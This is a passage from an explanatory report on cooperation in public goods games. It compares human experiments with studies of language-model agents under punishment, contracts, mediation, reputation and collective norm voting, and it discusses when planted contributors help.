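| Each giver fines each non-giver 0.2 | Everyone gives if five start by giving, and nobody does if three start |
| The operator fines each non-giver 0.8 | Everyone gives, from any start |

Fines between members create a tipping point and a stable state of high cooperation, even though the members have no inclination to match each other's giving. A fine from the operator removes the stable state of low cooperation, so the outcome no longer depends on how many members give at the start.

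The middle row assumes that givers are willing to pay to fine others. Members who care only about money would leave the fining to someone else. In an earlier version of their paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) cite a model in which some players are fair-minded enough to punish. Even if these players are a minority, they can enforce full cooperation when punishment is possible. Without punishment, a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating.

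Real players also judged each other's contributions against what the rest of the group gave. In fixed groups, each token a player gave below the others' average drew about 0.42 more punishment points, whether that average was high or low. Punishment of this kind protects whatever level of giving is already common, so early contributions may have some effect on where a group settles. Even so, eight of the ten fixed groups ended close to full giving. Players who were punished gave more afterwards, and generous players had less reason to cut their contributions.

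### Language models that can sanction each other

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a language model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Agents then contributed up to 20 tokens to their own group's pool, which grew by 60 percent. Members of the sanctioning group could spend further tokens on each other, and each token spent either added 1 token to another member's earnings or took away 3. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

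The researchers sorted the results into four patterns: giving that rose, fell, stayed fixed or swung back and forth.

| Model | Pattern | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Rising | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Rising | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rising | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Rising | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
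| o3-mini, high reasoning | Unstable | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | Fixed | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | Fixed | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | Falling | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Models that cooperated usually chose the sanctioning group, but this does not show that sanctions made them cooperate. The agents picked their own group, so a model already inclined to give may have been more likely to choose that one. The medium version of o3-mini chose the sanctioning group every time and still gave only about half of its tokens.

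The models also used sanctions differently from people. In the human experiment that inspired the design, players punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas all the models rewarded more often than they punished. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, so the group loses nothing, while each token spent on punishment destroys four. GPT-4o hardly punished at all, so the threat of punishment is unlikely to explain why it gave so much.

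### Whether reasoning leads to free-riding

The top four models in the table are ordinary language models, and the other five are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to free-ride. The evidence is uneven, because o1-preview and the high version of o3-mini each played only one game, and the medium version of o3-mini never gave 5 tokens or fewer. Developers have since replaced all nine models.

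Newer models do not divide in this way. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. In one-off dilemmas, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. In a three-player public goods game, Gemini earned practically the same with reasoning as without it. GPT-4o was the most cooperative of the six, but it still free-rode in about 80 percent of its public goods choices. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on written-out reasoning.

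The prompts may explain part of the change. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the goal open. In the collective-risk game, when there was no risk, a similar instruction nearly stopped some models from contributing. So newer models may free-ride because they are told to pursue their own interests, rather than because they reason. Many users will give their assistants similar instructions.

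### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules under which even a selfish player can do best by cooperating. They tried four kinds of rule:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see what those partners did before. In a fuller version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
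- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance what it will do for any number of players who delegate.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal and the players voted on which one to use. The dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. On the scale below, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The public goods columns show the published payoffs converted to this scale.

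| Rule | All four dilemmas | Public goods game | Public goods game after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | almost 100% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | 17% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | 10% | not calculated |

Contracts did best because they change the payoffs directly. In this public goods game, the pool grows by half and each unit given returns 0.5 to each of the three players, so the giver loses 0.5 overall. If a contract entitles everyone who gives to collect 0.3 from each of the other two, giving brings in 0.6, which more than covers the loss whatever the others do. The only stable outcome under such a contract is for all three to give, in which case the payments cancel out.

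A mediator acts for the players who delegate to it. It might give on everyone's behalf if all three players delegate, and withhold for those who delegate if anyone refuses. Nobody can then exploit a player who delegates, but one refusal is enough to stop cooperation. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when doing so was in their interest, which helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts. In a group of 64, cooperation would be very fragile if the mediator required everyone to delegate.

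The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Selection removed the little cooperation there was when there was no rule. When a rule was in place, selection removed the models that handled it badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. Payoff-based imitation had the opposite effect on written strategies in groups of 64, but the groups here had only two or three members, and a player could easily make cooperation depend on what the others did.

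Every simulation started with equal shares of the six models, so the starting mix could still affect the outcome. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of their rules. For example, a player gains nothing by accepting a contract that everyone else rejects.

### When partners change

Repetition and reputation both reward cooperation later, but repetition scored nearly twice as high. The relative gap was largest in the traveller's dilemma, where repetition achieved 36 percent of the possible gain and reputation 4 percent. The figures were 77 and 41 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, and 89 and 67 percent in the trust game.

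A stranger's record is partly hard to interpret. If an agent refuses to give to a known free-rider, the refusal appears in the agent's own history, where the next partner may mistake it for free-riding and refuse in turn. The fuller history was meant to prevent this by showing whom the agent had refused, but the models did worse with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing the models fewer past rounds tended to help.

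The models also punished defection more reliably than they rewarded cooperation. They defected in 80 to 100 percent of cases against partners that had just defected, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected in at least half of their first rounds, so many records began with a defection. Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few uncooperative players can spoil interactions for everyone.

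A calculation shows how quickly turnover can undermine cooperation that depends on repetition. Suppose a group gives until somebody withholds, then stops until one of the members is replaced and the group starts afresh. Let q be the chance that none of a player's partners is replaced before the next round. With multiplier r and N players, withholding one unit gains 1 − r/N now and costs r − 1 in every later round until the restart. Giving therefore pays only if

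(r − 1) × q / (1 − q) > 1 − r/N.

When the pool is doubled, a group of four can tolerate turnover of about 30 percent per round, but a group of 64 can tolerate only about 1 percent, because someone in a group that large is nearly always leaving.

Many deployments of AI agents resemble the second group. Users start and close assistants, companies replace models, and an agent that begins with an empty context does not remember who withheld cooperation earlier. High cooperation measured in a fixed group of agents poorly predicts cooperation in such a population, even if the models stay the same.

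Rules that take effect within the same round, such as punishment, depend much less on whether the same people stay together. Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups gave 11.5 tokens with punishment, more than fixed groups gave without it. Changing partners still had a drawback, because the reshuffled groups never agreed on how much to give. In their last round with punishment, the most common contribution accounted for only 14 percent of choices.

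The operator of a shared service could charge for every request above a set allowance. An assistant would then pay for overuse at once, whether or not it met the same users again. The operator would also have to stop users from splitting their work among several accounts to avoid the charge.

### Voting on a norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied both the rules and the starting attitudes of language-model agents. The agents fished in a lake whose stock regrew, but they were not told how their catch would affect the stock. They could pay to punish each other and could see how well some of their peers were doing. After each round, they proposed and voted on norms for the group, and then everyone read the winning text.

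Each agent started with a short statement of belief. The altruistic statements included "Preserve the lake for future generations", and the selfish ones were that agents should catch as much as possible. Groups began all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved or after 50 rounds.

| Share of the variation in survival time due to | Slow-growing stock | Fast-growing stock |
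|---|---|---|
| The model | 6% | 28% |
| The starting mix | 2% | 2% |
| The combination of the two | 11% | 4% |
| Differences between runs of the same kind | 81% | 65% |

The starting mix of altruistic and selfish agents had little effect on average, partly because starting with mostly altruistic agents helped some groups and hurt others. When fish were scarce, groups of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 survived longer if most agents started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever the mix. When fish were plentiful, groups of smaller models often survived longer if most agents started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

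Runs in the same condition also differed widely. This could mean that chance determined whether groups close to a tipping point ended up cooperating, or just that the game was noisy. With ten runs per condition, it is hard to tell which.

Gupta and colleagues also ran three of the models without the vote, without information about successful peers, or without either. Groups with neither survived for an average of 16 rounds, and groups that could only learn from successful peers survived for 18. Groups that could only vote survived for 27 rounds, or 38 if they had started selfish. Copying successful peers can spread overfishing, since the agent with the biggest catch looks successful until the stock collapses.

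The vote did not help every model. Voting groups of GPT-4o lasted about 17 rounds, compared with 32 for voting groups of the other two models. The vote also did not enforce the winning norm, which agents remained free to ignore. Still, the rules made a larger difference than the starting mix in this study, and so did the choice of model when fish were plentiful.

### Seeds alongside rules

These results suggest that planted contributors are redundant in some groups. If an operator's fine or a contract already makes giving the best choice, planted contributors add only what they give themselves. The Zurich groups whose contributions had fallen to 3 tokens recovered without a planted generous player. Paying for planted contributors in such groups would waste money, and their contributions could hide that a fine was too low.

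Seeds are more useful where a rule allows two stable states. In the group of ten, four planted members who always give and always fine would make giving worthwhile for the other six. If those others cared only about money, no number of seeds who gave but never fined would have this effect. Giving continues after the seeds leave if the ordinary members have started fining too, but it stops if they have relied on the seeds to impose the fines.

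When agents can make contracts, the most useful agent to plant in a group may be one that drafts good rules. Tewolde and colleagues found that a single well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the players to cooperate. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the contracts that models proposed would have made giving at least as good as withholding, whatever the other players did. One agent that reliably proposes such a contract might achieve more than a majority that gives unconditionally, if something outside the group enforces the payments.

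An experimenter could compare these possibilities by varying the number of seeds and the type of fine independently, then removing the seeds from some groups and the fine from others. If the operator's fine is enough, groups that have it should end at the same level of cooperation with or without seeds. If members have to fine each other, seeds that also fine others should make the most difference in groups just below the tipping point.
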